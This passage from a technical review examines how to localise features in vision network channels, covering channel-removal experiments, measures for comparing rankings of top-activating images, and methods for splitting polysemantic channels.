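Dhamdhere and colleagues applied this to 100 ImageNet photographs and a GoogLeNet with 5,484 channels in the layers they examined. On average, removing 3.7 high-conductance channels was enough to change the network's answer. Only three photographs needed more than ten removals, and none needed more than 16. The result depended heavily on how the channels were chosen. When they used an earlier measure that leaves out the change in the channel's output, removing its top ten channels changed the answer for only five of the 100 photographs.

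Removing one fixed set of channels can also greatly reduce accuracy across a whole dataset. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) scores each channel by its average contribution to accuracy when it joins random groups of other channels, so channels that duplicate each other still get some credit. If either of two channels adds 10 points and having both adds no more, removing them one at a time gives each a score of 0, but each has a Shapley value of 5. Removing the top 10 of the 17,216 channels before Inception-v3's final layer lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random channels did not change accuracy.

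Kaixiang Shu's *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* reports the contrasting result. Shu kept only 103 of the 1,024 channels in the last layer of ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, fell from 88.23 to 87.50 per cent. Shu selected the channels one at a time, each time adding the one whose scores varied most in ways that the channels already chosen couldn't account for. But 103 channels chosen at random did just as well, with 87.51 per cent.

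Shu also trained a new linear classifier on the remaining channels, which makes a large difference. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is the sum of two channels that both detect dogs, and each gives 3 for some photograph. The total of 6 beats a score of 4 for "fox". Removing one channel lowers the "dog" score to 3, so the answer becomes "fox". A new classifier can double the weight on the other channel and bring the "dog" score back to 6.

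Dhamdhere and colleagues kept the original weights and chose the channels, from anywhere in the network, that contributed most to one answer for one photograph. A switch from one breed of dog to a similar one would have counted as a success. Shu did not select channels with the aim of doing damage. The two results are therefore compatible, since a particular answer can depend on a few channels even if the rest of the layer contains enough information to train a replacement classifier.

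The amount of spare information also varies between networks and tasks. Shu repeated the test with three other networks and with Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of dog breeds:

| Network | CIFAR-100: all channels | Selected 10% | Random 10% | Dogs: all channels | Selected 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 88.2% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 91.8% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 78.8% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 85.3% | 84.5% |
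| DenseNet-121 | 82.6% | 81.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% | 71.6% | 57.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 78.6% | 68.1% | 65.3% |

DenseNet-121 lost more than 21 points on dog breeds when the 10 per cent were random, so its channels were far from interchangeable.

With an even smaller set, only 21 of ConvNeXt's channels, the new classifier still got 82.2 per cent right on CIFAR-100. This is the most informative figure for localisation, because 21 channels cannot include one for each of 100 classes. The classifier must have told most of the classes apart by combinations of channels, which is good evidence of a distributed code for classes, though some of the 21 channels could still respond to a single narrower feature, such as fur.

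### Does every channel contain the whole scene?

Shu links this redundancy to pictures made by a method called inversion, which takes a channel's activation map for one photograph and sends it backwards through the network to produce an image. The backward pass uses the network's derivatives, which describe how a small change in each pixel would change the channel's response. At the boundaries between stages, a correction brings the signal to a standard contrast, then applies a scale and offset. Training adjusts only these scales and offsets, so that the inversions of all the channels, weighted by their activity, add up to the original photograph.

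The resulting images show the object, its background and the general layout, whether the channel is strongly or weakly active. On average, a single shared pattern accounted for 77 per cent of the energy (the sum of the squared pixel values) in ConvNeXt's inversions of bird photographs and 96 per cent in ResNet-50's inversions of pet photographs. The highest figure for scrambled versions was about 20 per cent. Shu calls this arrangement "holographic" because each channel seems to contain the whole scene.

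This raises the question of how the classifier can pick out the bird. Shu writes each channel's inversion as a multiple of the shared scene plus a remainder of its own. If *w* is the classifier's weight for a channel and *C* is the amount of shared scene in its inversion, the weighted sum over all channels is

(Σ *wC*) × shared scene + Σ (*w* × remainder)

Some weights are positive and others negative, so the part that the channels share can cancel, leaving mainly what is particular to each channel. In ConvNeXt, the group of channels with positive weights and the group with negative weights each placed 42.5 per cent of their energy on the bird. When Shu added the two groups together, the share rose to 72.2 per cent.

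The arithmetic is sound, but the pictures are weak evidence that each channel carries the whole scene. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, while a channel in ConvNeXt's last layer represents it with a 7-by-7 activation map, or 49 values. The fine detail in an inversion can't come from those 49 values, so it must enter on the way back to the image, through derivatives that depend on the photograph. The corrections also raise faint signals to a standard contrast, which may be why even weakly active channels produce a recognisable scene.

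*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) analysed two older methods that also send signals backwards through a network, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. It concluded that they partly recover the input image and in principle have nothing to do with the network's decisions. The main cause was an extra ReLU on the backward path. Shu uses ordinary derivatives, so the proof does not apply directly, but Shu's method may have a similar problem.

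Shu's own controls add to the doubt. With untrained corrections, the inversions were about as spread out as with trained ones but barely resembled the photograph. For the bird photographs, their similarity to it was 0.014, compared with 0.378 after training, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Adding a mild penalty for spread-out inversions made them more concentrated and raised the similarity to 0.472. The network was the same each time, so the breadth of the scene in an inversion depends partly on the training objective. Shu doesn't report a more direct test, which would be to replace the channel's activation map with a random one and change nothing else. If the scene still appeared, it could not be coming from the channel.

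The inversions do contain some useful information about the channels. Shu used them to rank channels by how concentrated their inversions were on the tail, then repeated the removal experiment with Birman cats, this time without retraining the classifier. With 70 per cent of the channels removed, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 if the tail channels were removed first, 0.88 if they were removed last and 0.83 if the order was random.

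The ranking clearly separates channels that matter more for Birmans from channels that matter less. It doesn't show that the more important channels matter because of the tail, since Shu did not compare it with a ranking based on the cat's face or on a patch of background. Channels that concentrate on any part of the cat might matter more than the rest.

Even the original classifier gave the correct breed an average probability of 0.83 after randomly losing 70 per cent of the layer, so new weights are not the only reason a network can tolerate such losses. This also helps explain the contrast with Dhamdhere and colleagues. The classifier's task was probably easier than theirs, with 37 breeds to choose from instead of 1,000 classes.

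## How is a change in the order of top images measured, and what does it mean?

To test whether a channel still responds to the same things after a modification, researchers rank the same images by the channel's score before and after the change and compare the two orders. They may modify the network, for example by changing its weights, or the images, for example by painting out the ears. Accuracy after a removal measures how much worse the network's answers get, so it doesn't show whether a particular channel still responds to the same things.

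Ranking images by how strongly they activate a unit is routine. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranks 50,000 images by each unit's mean activation and gives the top 20 to a model to identify what they have in common. Comparing two rankings is harder because the usual measures can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Ways to compare two rankings

The simplest measure is top-*k* overlap:

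top-*k* overlap = number of images in both the old and the new top *k* / *k*

If six of a channel's top ten images are still in the top ten after the modification, the top-*k* overlap is 0.6. An image that slips from 10th to 11th place counts as lost, just like one that falls to last place. Some studies use the Jaccard index instead, which divides the number of shared images by the number that appear in either list. This gives 6/14, or 0.43, for the same result, so its values aren't comparable with top-*k* overlap.

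Kendall's tau uses the whole ranking. It takes every possible pair of images and checks whether both rankings put the same one first:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With *n* images there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Four images make six pairs, so if only the first two images swap places, five pairs keep their order and one is reversed, and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means that the order is unchanged and −1 that it is reversed, while two unrelated rankings give a value near 0. Tau gives every rank the same importance, as *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) points out, so a swap between ranks 1 and 2 lowers it as much as a swap between ranks 900 and 901. This is a drawback for anyone interested mainly in the top images.

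Rank-biased overlap is a compromise that Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced for comparing the results of search engines. It calculates the top-*k* overlap at every depth, starting with the top image alone (*A*₁), then the top two (*A*₂), and so on, and takes a weighted average:

rank-biased overlap = (1 − *p*) × (*A*₁ + *pA*₂ + *p*²*A*₃ + …)

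The researcher chooses *p*, a number between 0 and 1. A small *p* puts nearly all the weight on the first few images, while a *p* close to 1 spreads it further down the list. The result ranges from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1, for identical lists.

The change in percentile measures how far a single image has moved in the ranking. It is the number of places moved, divided by the number of images and multiplied by 100. This is useful when a researcher edits one photograph and wants to know where it now ranks among thousands of unedited ones.

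All these measures treat images as unrelated items, so replacing one monarch butterfly with another counts the same as replacing it with a lorry. An image encoder can tell these cases apart. It is a separate network that turns each image into a list of numbers, and images with similar content should get similar lists. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, used CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, to calculate

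change = (old–old similarity − old–new similarity) / old–other similarity

Here "old–old" is the average similarity among the channel's old top images, "old–new" is the average similarity between its old and new top images, and "old–other" is the average similarity between its old top images and those of the other channels. If these are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the change is 0.2. The change would be 0.6 if the new top images were no more similar to the old ones than other channels' top images are.

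The largest expected change depends on how similar the old images were to each other. Suppose half of them showed clocks and half showed cauliflowers, with an average similarity of 0.6. Replacing them all with unrelated images would then give a change of only 0.2. A change of 0.2 can therefore mean a slight shift in a channel with very uniform top images or a complete replacement in a polysemantic one.

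The encoder is also only a rough guide to whether a channel needs a new label. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) compared 500 random pairs of units in the final layer of a ResNet-50. The similarity of two units' top ten images had a correlation of only 0.44 with the similarity of their automatically generated labels. Errors in those labels may partly explain why the correlation was not higher.

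### Two opposite cases

The measures disagree most when a modification affects only the top of the ranking or only the rest of it. In a ranking of 1,000 images, an example of the first case is a modification that sends the top ten images to the bottom and leaves the order otherwise unchanged. An example of the second is a modification that leaves the top ten in place and shuffles the other 990 at random.

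| Measure | Top ten sent to the bottom | Top ten kept, the rest shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.96 | about 0.02 |
| Rank-biased overlap (*p* = 0.9) | 0.14 | about 0.86 |
| Average change in percentile, old top ten | 99 points | 0 points |
| Average change in percentile, other images | 1 point | about 33 points |

In the first case, only the pairs made up of one old top image and one other image change their order. There are 10 × 990 = 9,900 of these among 499,500 pairs, so

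tau = (489,600 − 9,900) / 499,500 = 0.96

In the second case, the same 9,900 pairs are certain to keep their order, and so are the 45 pairs within the top ten. About half of the remaining pairs keep their order by chance and the other half reverse it, so they cancel out. Tau is therefore about 9,945/499,500, or 0.02.

In the first case, a researcher who looked only at the top ten images would relabel the channel, even though it still ranks 98 per cent of all image pairs in the same order. In the second case, the researcher would keep the old label, even though the channel's responses to 99 per cent of the images are now unrelated to its earlier responses.

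Larger datasets make tau even less sensitive to the top images. With 50,000 images, moving the top ten to the bottom gives a tau of 0.9992. Rank-biased overlap depends on *p* but barely on the size of the dataset. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the score in the first case from 0.14 to 0.73. A study should therefore report *p* with the result. Reporting top-*k* overlap and tau as well is safer, because readers can't tell from a single number where in the ranking the change occurred.

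### What the combinations can mean

Together, the top images and tau give four combinations, and each has several possible explanations:

| Top images | Tau | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | High | The channel responds to a single robust feature. Or it responds to several, and the modification affected none of them. Or the modification was too small to matter. |
| Changed | High | The change is confined to the extreme tail. Or a second feature has come forward. Or near-ties and duplicates have swapped places. |
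| Stable | Low | The strongest response is intact, but weaker ones have changed, perhaps because the channel has lost a second feature. Or the weaker responses were mostly noise. |
| Changed | Low | The modification has rewritten the channel. Or its old role has moved to another channel. Or its scores are now so small that their order is mostly noise. |

There is no standard threshold for a high tau. A tau of 0.6 may reflect a large change in order for a tiny adjustment to the weights, but a small one for retraining half the network.

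A second feature can appear in the top images when the response to the first one weakens. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a channel near the end of a ResNet-50 that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. If a modification removed only the response to snow, images of dogs would rank highest. With ten snow scenes among 1,000 photographs, the result would look much like the first case above. The channel would seem to have learned to respond to dogs, although it already did so before the modification.

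The second feature can also reach the top images because its own response grows. Say a channel receives 10 from an ear and 10 from a folded napkin, but an earlier channel subtracts 9 when it detects a laid table. Ears then score 10 and napkins on tables score 1. If someone removes the earlier channel, these napkins also score 10 and push some of the ears out of the top images, even though the response to ears hasn't changed. Researchers can tell the two situations apart by comparing the old top images' scores before and after the modification, which none of the rank measures do.

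In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) looked for images that strongly excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. For a curve detector in GoogLeNet, some of these images contained a curve at the preferred angle in one place and a curve at an opposing angle in another. Their effects on the unit nearly cancelled, so an image can contain a channel's feature and still rank low.

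### When a new order means very little

An image that drops from rank 1 to rank 40 out of 50,000 is no longer in the top ten but is still in the top 0.1 per cent. Its percentile changes by only 0.08 points. If many images have nearly the same score, a tiny disturbance can move an image that far.

How close the top images' scores are depends on the channel. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) found that the positive activations of one curve-detecting unit in GoogLeNet roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which each equal step up in activation is rarer by the same factor. In such a distribution, the average gap between rank k and rank k + 1 is the mean divided by k. The gap between 10th and 11th place is therefore, on average, a tenth of the gap between 1st and 2nd, and small disturbances will often move images across the edge of the top ten. But the scores at ranks 1 and 40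 differ on average by more than four times the mean, so in this kind of channel a fall from 1st to 40th place is not a swap between nearly tied images. A simple way to tell small shifts from large falls is to count how many of the old top ten are still in the new top 100.

Exact ties cause a different problem. After ReLU, a channel in a deep layer may output zero at every position for many images, and the ranking among those images is then arbitrary. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images score zero both before and after a modification, while the order of the 200 active images becomes completely random. The value of tau depends almost entirely on how the researcher handles the ties:

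| Treatment of the 800 tied images | Tau |
|---|---|
| Sort them by file name both times | 0.96 |
| Correct for the ties (the variant called tau-b) | 0.89 |
| Average over all ways of breaking the ties | 0.32 |
| Leave them out | about 0 |

The first three values are high mainly because the same 800 images are inactive both times. That is real information about the channel, but it hides a complete change in the order of the active images. Sorting by file name is the worst choice because it adds more than 300,000 pairs that agree only because the files have the same names. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) reports the same kind of inflation when search results with equal scores are sorted by document number. It recommends handling ties explicitly and provides versions of rank-biased overlap that do so.

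Duplicates can also distort the comparison. If a dataset contains several photographs of the same bird taken seconds apart, they will have almost the same score, and swapping one for another lowers the top-*k* overlap without changing what the top images show. An image encoder would reveal that the swapped images are nearly identical. Duplicates can also make a channel look more specific than it is, because ten copies of one photograph have a lot in common.

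### The same channel with another score or dataset

The order of top images depends on how the researcher calculates the channel score, so it can change even when the network and the images stay the same. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) gives an example from a network trained to line up certain units with named concepts. In the second layer, the top ten images for the "bed" unit had warm colours when the score was the mean, but mainly showed boundaries between colours when it was the maximum.

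A score for the whole image can also hide the loss of a small feature. Suppose a 14-by-14 activation map has a value of 10 where there is an ear and 0.2 at the other 195 positions, giving a mean of 0.25. If a modification removes the response to the ear but raises the other values to 0.26, the mean rises slightly, to 0.26, while the maximum falls from 10 to 0.26. Ranked by the mean, the image might keep its place or even rise, although the channel no longer responds to ears. Repeating the comparison with both the mean and the maximum, and checking where in the image the channel responds, can therefore help detect such a loss.

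Some features only make sense at this smaller scale. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined features that sparse autoencoders had found in vision transformers. Many early features looked uninterpretable in whole images but consistent in the image patches that activated them most. One responded to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fitted neatly inside a patch. Such a feature would respond differently if the image were shifted by a few pixels, even though its content stayed the same.

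The dataset matters even more. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 units of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, once with each of two image collections. About half of the units got very different labels. One unit was labelled a pool-table detector with the first collection and a horse detector with the second. The collections differ greatly in content. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of the images in one and 0.5 per cent in the other.

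These units could be polysemantic, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a unit's overlap with the label from the other collection was usually below the threshold for a detector. This is some evidence against polysemanticity, though a very rare concept can't reach the threshold even if the unit responds to it every time.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example from a language model. The sentences that most activated one neuron were about the meaning of songs in one dataset, historical events in a second, and people taking objects out of pockets and bags in a third. Across four datasets, the neurons that the researchers examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns. Top sentences shared a pattern about as often for random mixtures of neurons (82 per cent) as for single neurons (80 per cent), while random sets of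 sentences shared one only 14 per cent of the time. A clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron itself is special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the datasets, which each contain only a narrow range of sentences and occupy separate regions of the model's internal space. Broad collections of photographs may suffer less from this. Still, anyone testing a modification should rank the same images before and after it, then repeat the comparison with a second collection. Tau can't compare the two collections directly, because both rankings must contain the same images.

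### Looking below the top images

Even a good comparison of a channel's top ten images leaves out almost all of the channel's effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the effect on each of 50,000 images. They combined the change in accuracy with the change in loss and ignored the sign, so that harm and benefit both counted. On average, a channel's top 100 images accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect, the top 10 per cent of images for 31 per cent, and the top half for 77 per cent.

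The top 100 images account for about 1.5 per cent of the channel's effect but make up only 0.2 per cent of the dataset, so each still has about 7.6 times the effect of an average image. The 1.5 per cent figure may be too low, because replacing a channel with zero can disturb images on which it was near its usual value. But the error would have to be very large for the top ten images to represent most of what the channel does.

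Looking only at the top images also leaves a label ambiguous. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe a unit that responds to pets and is tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three images that activate it all show pets, which are also animals, so both labels seem to fit perfectly. "Animal" is ruled out only because the unit doesn't respond to the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. They also tested 18 methods of scoring labels to see whether the score fell when they removed half of a label's correct examples or added wrong ones, and only five methods reliably gave a lower score. The five included the correlation between the label and the unit's activation across all images, but not the share of top images that fit the label.

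The same ambiguity affects comparisons over time. Dogs and cats could still fill the top ten if a modification made this unit respond moderately to bears, and the overlap would then be 1.

Researchers therefore need images from the whole range of activation. Choosing them completely at random is inefficient because strong responses are rare. The curve detector that Cammarata and colleagues studied was active in only 11 per cent of cases, and usually weakly. They divided the range of activation into bands of equal width and drew the same number of images from each. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of these images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at an opposing angle.

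The groups separated cleanly, with good curves activating the unit strongly, curves that were too flat or slightly tilted activating it more weakly, and curves at an opposing angle producing the most negative values (before ReLU). This was good evidence that the unit detects curves. The top images alone could not have provided it, because many of them showed clocks, and someone looking only at them could easily have labelled the unit a clock detector.

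Taking equal numbers of images from each band misrepresents how often the channel responds to each kind of image, so the results must be weighted by how common each band is. Cammarata and colleagues also multiplied by the activation, since a strong response has more influence on later layers. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total activity. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noise, and found faint curves in many of the images labelled as unrelated. Their explanation is plausible, but 45 per cent is a lot of activity to attribute to errors and noise.

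*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of sampling more systematic. Its method more often selects images that are likely to affect the result and gives them less weight to compensate, so an image that is 50 times as likely to be selected counts a fiftieth as much. This reduced the number of images that people had to label by a factor of about 30. Labelling all the images for one unit and one label would have cost about $600.

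Labelling errors are a serious problem for rare features. Raters in that study were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If 50 out of 50,000 images show a feature, a single rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 43 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The researchers therefore combine several ratings for each image and account for how rare the feature is.

The number of images in each band also limits what a comparison can show. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses a standard bound on the error of a share estimated from *m* randomly chosen images. With 95 per cent probability, the error is at most √(1.84/*m*), or 14 percentage points for 100 images. If the share of dogs in a band of 100 images rises from 20 to 30 per cent after a modification, this bound can't rule out chance.

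### How much change would any edit cause?

A top-10 overlap as low as 0.3 is still far above chance. With 50,000 images, the expected overlap of two random top tens is 10/50,000, or 0.0002. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for sets of neurons in a language model. Their average Jaccard index of 0.073 was about 24 times the value for random sets of the same size.

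Random rankings are too easy a baseline for most questions about channels, because a modified network is usually still similar to the original, so its rankings will almost always agree with the original's better than chance. It is more useful to ask whether the modification changed the order more than an arbitrary edit of the same size would have.

For a network, the baseline could be random changes to the same weights, scaled so that the layer's outputs change by the same average amount as under the change being studied. Matching only the size of the weight changes is less reliable, because some weights affect the outputs far more than others. Kousar and Zia used a similar control for the removal of whole blocks. For an edited photograph, the baseline could be the same edit applied to an equally large area elsewhere. Some of these areas should be on the same object, because painting over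 a dog's leg is a fairer comparison with painting over its ear than painting over the lawn is.

A single random edit isn't enough for a baseline. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) compared pairs of edits to the same photograph, using photographs that strongly activated a unit. The difference in activation between the two edits varied widely, even relative to the activation of the original. If the edit of interest lowers the top-10 overlap to 0.3, and 100 random edits of the same size give values between 0.2 and 0.5, the result is within the range of the random edits, even if the new top images look very different.

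Another baseline leaves the network and the images unedited and changes only which images are in the dataset. Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the old one, with some images included several times and others not at all. They label each unit on many such datasets, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of one. If a channel's label often changes from "ski" to "snowmobile" across these datasets, the same change after a modification to the network is weak evidence that the modification caused it.

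The bootstrap is less suitable for top-*k* overlap. Each resampled dataset leaves out about 37 per cent of the original images, so on average about the same share of the original top ten will be missing, whatever the channel responds to. Comparing the top images by label or with an image encoder avoids this problem.

### Has the feature moved to another channel?

A channel is identified only by its position in the layer. If someone swapped channels 12 and 77, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network would give the same outputs. But channel 12 would now have channel 77's old top images, and its tau might be close to 0. Comparing only channel 12 before and after the swap would suggest that the feature it detects had changed, when that feature had just moved to channel 77.

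Nanfack and colleagues call this the whack-a-mole problem. To check for it, they compare the old ranking of a channel with the new rankings of all the other channels and take the best match. Since some channels were similar from the start, they divide by the best match among the other channels before the modification:

moved-feature ratio = highest tau with another channel afterwards / highest tau with another channel before

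Suppose the best match for channel 12 had a tau of 0.2 before the modification and 0.7 afterwards. The ratio is 3.5, which is good evidence that another channel has taken over its role. If the best match was already 0.65, the ratio is only 1.08, because the feature had a near-copy before the modification and little has moved. The ratio becomes unreliable if the earlier match is close to zero, so reporting both values is useful. Nanfack and colleagues make the same comparison with the encoder's similarity between top images, which can detect a feature that has moved even if the weaker responses are different in the new channel.

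Researchers can also compare the scores themselves instead of the ranks. To compare two separate networks, *Complete or Sparse* (2026) finds the largest correlation, ignoring sign, between each unit in the first network and any unit in the second. The same calculation would work for two versions of one network. However, ignoring the sign is questionable for channels after ReLU, because a channel that is active for everything except ears would count as a match for an ear channel, although it gives the next layer a very different signal.

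Both checks test for a single replacement channel, so they would miss a feature that had spread over ten channels. To detect this, a researcher could train a linear model to predict the old scores of channel 12 from all the channels in the modified layer, and test it on new images. The researcher should also train the same kind of model on the other channels of the original layer. If those channels already predicted channel 12 well, a good prediction from the modified layer doesn't mean that the feature has moved. Even after a clear match, only ablation can show whether the network uses the feature in its new place.

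### Stability is not localisation

Even if a channel passes all these tests, its stability doesn't establish exclusive, complete or causal localisation. Suppose its top images show dogs' ears and remain at the top after the modification, tau is high, and random edits of the same size change the order more. The channel may also respond to napkins, if the modification affected neither response. Other channels may carry the ear feature just as reliably, and later layers may not use this channel's output at all.

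A nearly unchanged order can result from a distributed representation in the previous layer. Suppose ten earlier channels each contribute a tenth of the ear channel's response. Removing one of them lowers its response to every ear photograph by about 10 per cent and hardly affects their order. If a single earlier channel supplied the whole response, removing it would destroy the ranking. The ear channel could be equally specific in both networks, and equally important to the network's answer.

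A fragile ranking of top images is weak evidence that a feature is distributed, and showing that it is would also take evidence from the other channels. A feature that depends on a single chain of channels is highly localised, yet a modification anywhere along the chain can erase it. The top images may also change while the channel's usual behaviour stays the same. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) argues on theoretical grounds that one can construct a network in which a unit's top natural images don't match what the unit is usually selective for.

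## Do a channel's top images survive changes to the network?

A channel in a deep layer gets its inputs from the channels in the layer before. If digital clocks excite channel 1660 of ResNet-50 through one set of these inputs and cauliflowers through another, cutting the second set should remove the cauliflowers from the channel's top images and leave the clocks. If both excite it through the same inputs, cutting inputs can't remove one without the other, and the channel is probably responding to something that clocks and cauliflowers share.

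### Cutting the inputs for cauliflowers

Hesse and colleagues used this idea in 2025 to find polysemantic channels and split them. To measure how much an earlier unit contributes to a later one, they multiplied the earlier unit's output by the effect that a small change in that output would have on the later unit, then added up the results over all positions.

The first step is to find channels that matter to at least two ImageNet classes. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, a channel qualifies for a class if it supplies more than 3 per cent of the layer's total contribution to the class score in more than 75 per cent of the class's training photographs. If all 2,048 channels contributed equally, each would supply about 0.05 per cent, so only channels with a large influence on a class qualify.

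Some of these channels respond to a single feature that several classes share, such as the snout of several breeds of dog. To find the others, Hesse and colleagues calculate the average contribution of every channel in the layer before, separately for each class. They then compare the two lists of contributions, *a* for clocks and *b* for cauliflowers:

cosine similarity = Σ *ab* / (√Σ*a*² × √Σ*b*²)

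The similarity is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions, and close to 0 if each class depends on different channels. Hesse and colleagues call a channel polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5, so channel 1660, at 0.47, counts as polysemantic.

An invented channel with only three inputs shows how the comparison and the split work:

| | Clock photograph | Cauliflower photograph |
|---|---|---|
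| Input from a channel for glowing digits | 6 | 1 |
| Input from a channel for white lumps | 1 | 6 |
| Input from a channel for sharp contrast | 3 | 3 |
| **Original channel** (all three inputs) | 10 | 10 |
| **New clock channel** (digits and contrast) | 9 | 4 |
| **New cauliflower channel** (lumps and contrast) | 4 | 9 |
| **Residual channel** (contrast only) | 3 | 3 |

The cosine similarity is (6 × 1 + 1 × 6 + 3 × 3)/46, or 0.46. To split the channel, the method makes three copies of it and cuts some of each copy's incoming weights. The first copy loses the inputs that contribute clearly more for cauliflowers, and the second loses those that contribute clearly more for clocks. Both still receive the shared input, which would now count twice, so the network subtracts the third copy, which receives only that input. For the clock photograph, this gives 9 + 4 − 3 = 10, so the rest of the network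 receives the same signal as it did from the original channel.

Hesse and colleagues tested the split of channel 1660 on photographs they had not used to make it. One new channel responded to clocks about as strongly as the original had and barely responded to cauliflowers, while the other did the opposite. Each new channel's strongest responses all came from one class. A synthetic image generated to activate the clock channel still contained faint cauliflower patterns, perhaps because the two channels share some of their inputs.

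They then split every channel in the layer that met their definition. On average, the new channels had these responses, as a percentage of the original channel's response:

| | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the first concept | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Photographs with the second concept | −21% | 125% | 0% |

A new channel can exceed 100 per cent because some of the inputs it lost had been lowering the response. On photographs with the first concept, for example, the inputs for the second concept lower the response by about 9 per cent, so cutting them raises it. (The first two columns minus the third should come to exactly 100 per cent. They come to 105 and 104, a small discrepancy that Hesse and colleagues do not explain.)

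The evidence that the original channel detected two features is that each new channel responds to one class and hardly at all to the other, and that the shared inputs contribute almost nothing on balance. The exact sum is not evidence, because the two halves would add up to the original even if the incoming weights were divided at random. However, this result covers only channels selected because their inputs differed between two classes. Hesse and colleagues do not report how many such channels there were, or how the order of the clocks changed when the cauliflowers disappeared.

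They chose the threshold of 0.5 by hand, after checking that almost all the pairs of classes below it were far apart in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Channel 1660's similarity is only just below the threshold. A similarity below the threshold also doesn't prove that a channel responds to two features. A wheel detector might receive its input from a channel for spokes in photographs of bicycles and from a channel for hubcaps in photographs of cars. It would be polysemantic by this definition, although it responds only to wheels.

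### Sorting the top images by their inputs

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses a channel's inputs to sort its top images, without class labels or changes to the weights. For each of the 100 images that activate the channel most, it lists how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to that activation. A clustering program then divides the 100 lists into two groups of similar lists. Each group counts as a "virtual" channel, and a new image belongs to the group whose average list is closer to its own.

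To check the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that excited the channel and used CLIP to measure how different the crops looked. In all three ResNets they tested, the groups were more clearly separated than those from an earlier method, which sorts images by the activity of the channel's whole layer. The earlier method does worse because it can separate images by things that have no effect on the channel. For example, one channel responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its layer's activity also depends on whether the photograph contains a boat or an aeroplane.

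In a ResNet-50, the top images of some channels separated into groups with no obvious connection. One channel's top images separated into printed letters and orcas, and another's into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard.

To estimate how common polysemantic channels are, Dreyer and colleagues grouped the images by appearance. The clustering program always returns the number of groups it is told to find, even if a channel responds to only one feature, so they measured how much further apart crops from different groups were than crops from the same group. The difference was large for a few hundred of the ResNet-50's 2,048 channels and smaller for the rest. When they used more than two groups, the groups often became more alike, which also suggests that most channels are fairly specific. But of five channels they picked at random, three looked polysemantic, and one of those seemed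 to respond to three features. Five is a very small sample, and both results cover only the top 100 images.

Sorting a channel's top images by the channel's inputs can give different groups from sorting them by appearance. Channel 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, and its top images include toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, but the channel's inputs are similar for both. Someone who judged the channel by the look of its top images would call it polysemantic, but its inputs suggest that it detects one feature, a triangle, rather than ears.

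The grouping may also be misleading if many of the top images show the same kind of thing, such as lacewings. Their lists are so alike that the program may put them in one group and all the other images in the second, regardless of what those others have in common.

Bağcı and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2026, mainly in vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. Their method groups a unit's strongest responses by their inputs, without labels, and creates a new unit for each group. An incoming weight that clearly matters more to one group goes to that group's unit, and the new units share the remaining weights equally. The new units therefore add up exactly to the original, which guarantees that the network's accuracy doesn't change. In DINOv2, one unit became two and another became four, and accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent.

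Bağcı and colleagues point out that because this method splits each original unit separately, new units from different originals may respond to the same concept. Splitting a channel can thus produce channels that are closer to responding to a single feature, but it can't stop other channels from carrying the same feature.

### Keeping one channel and removing the rest

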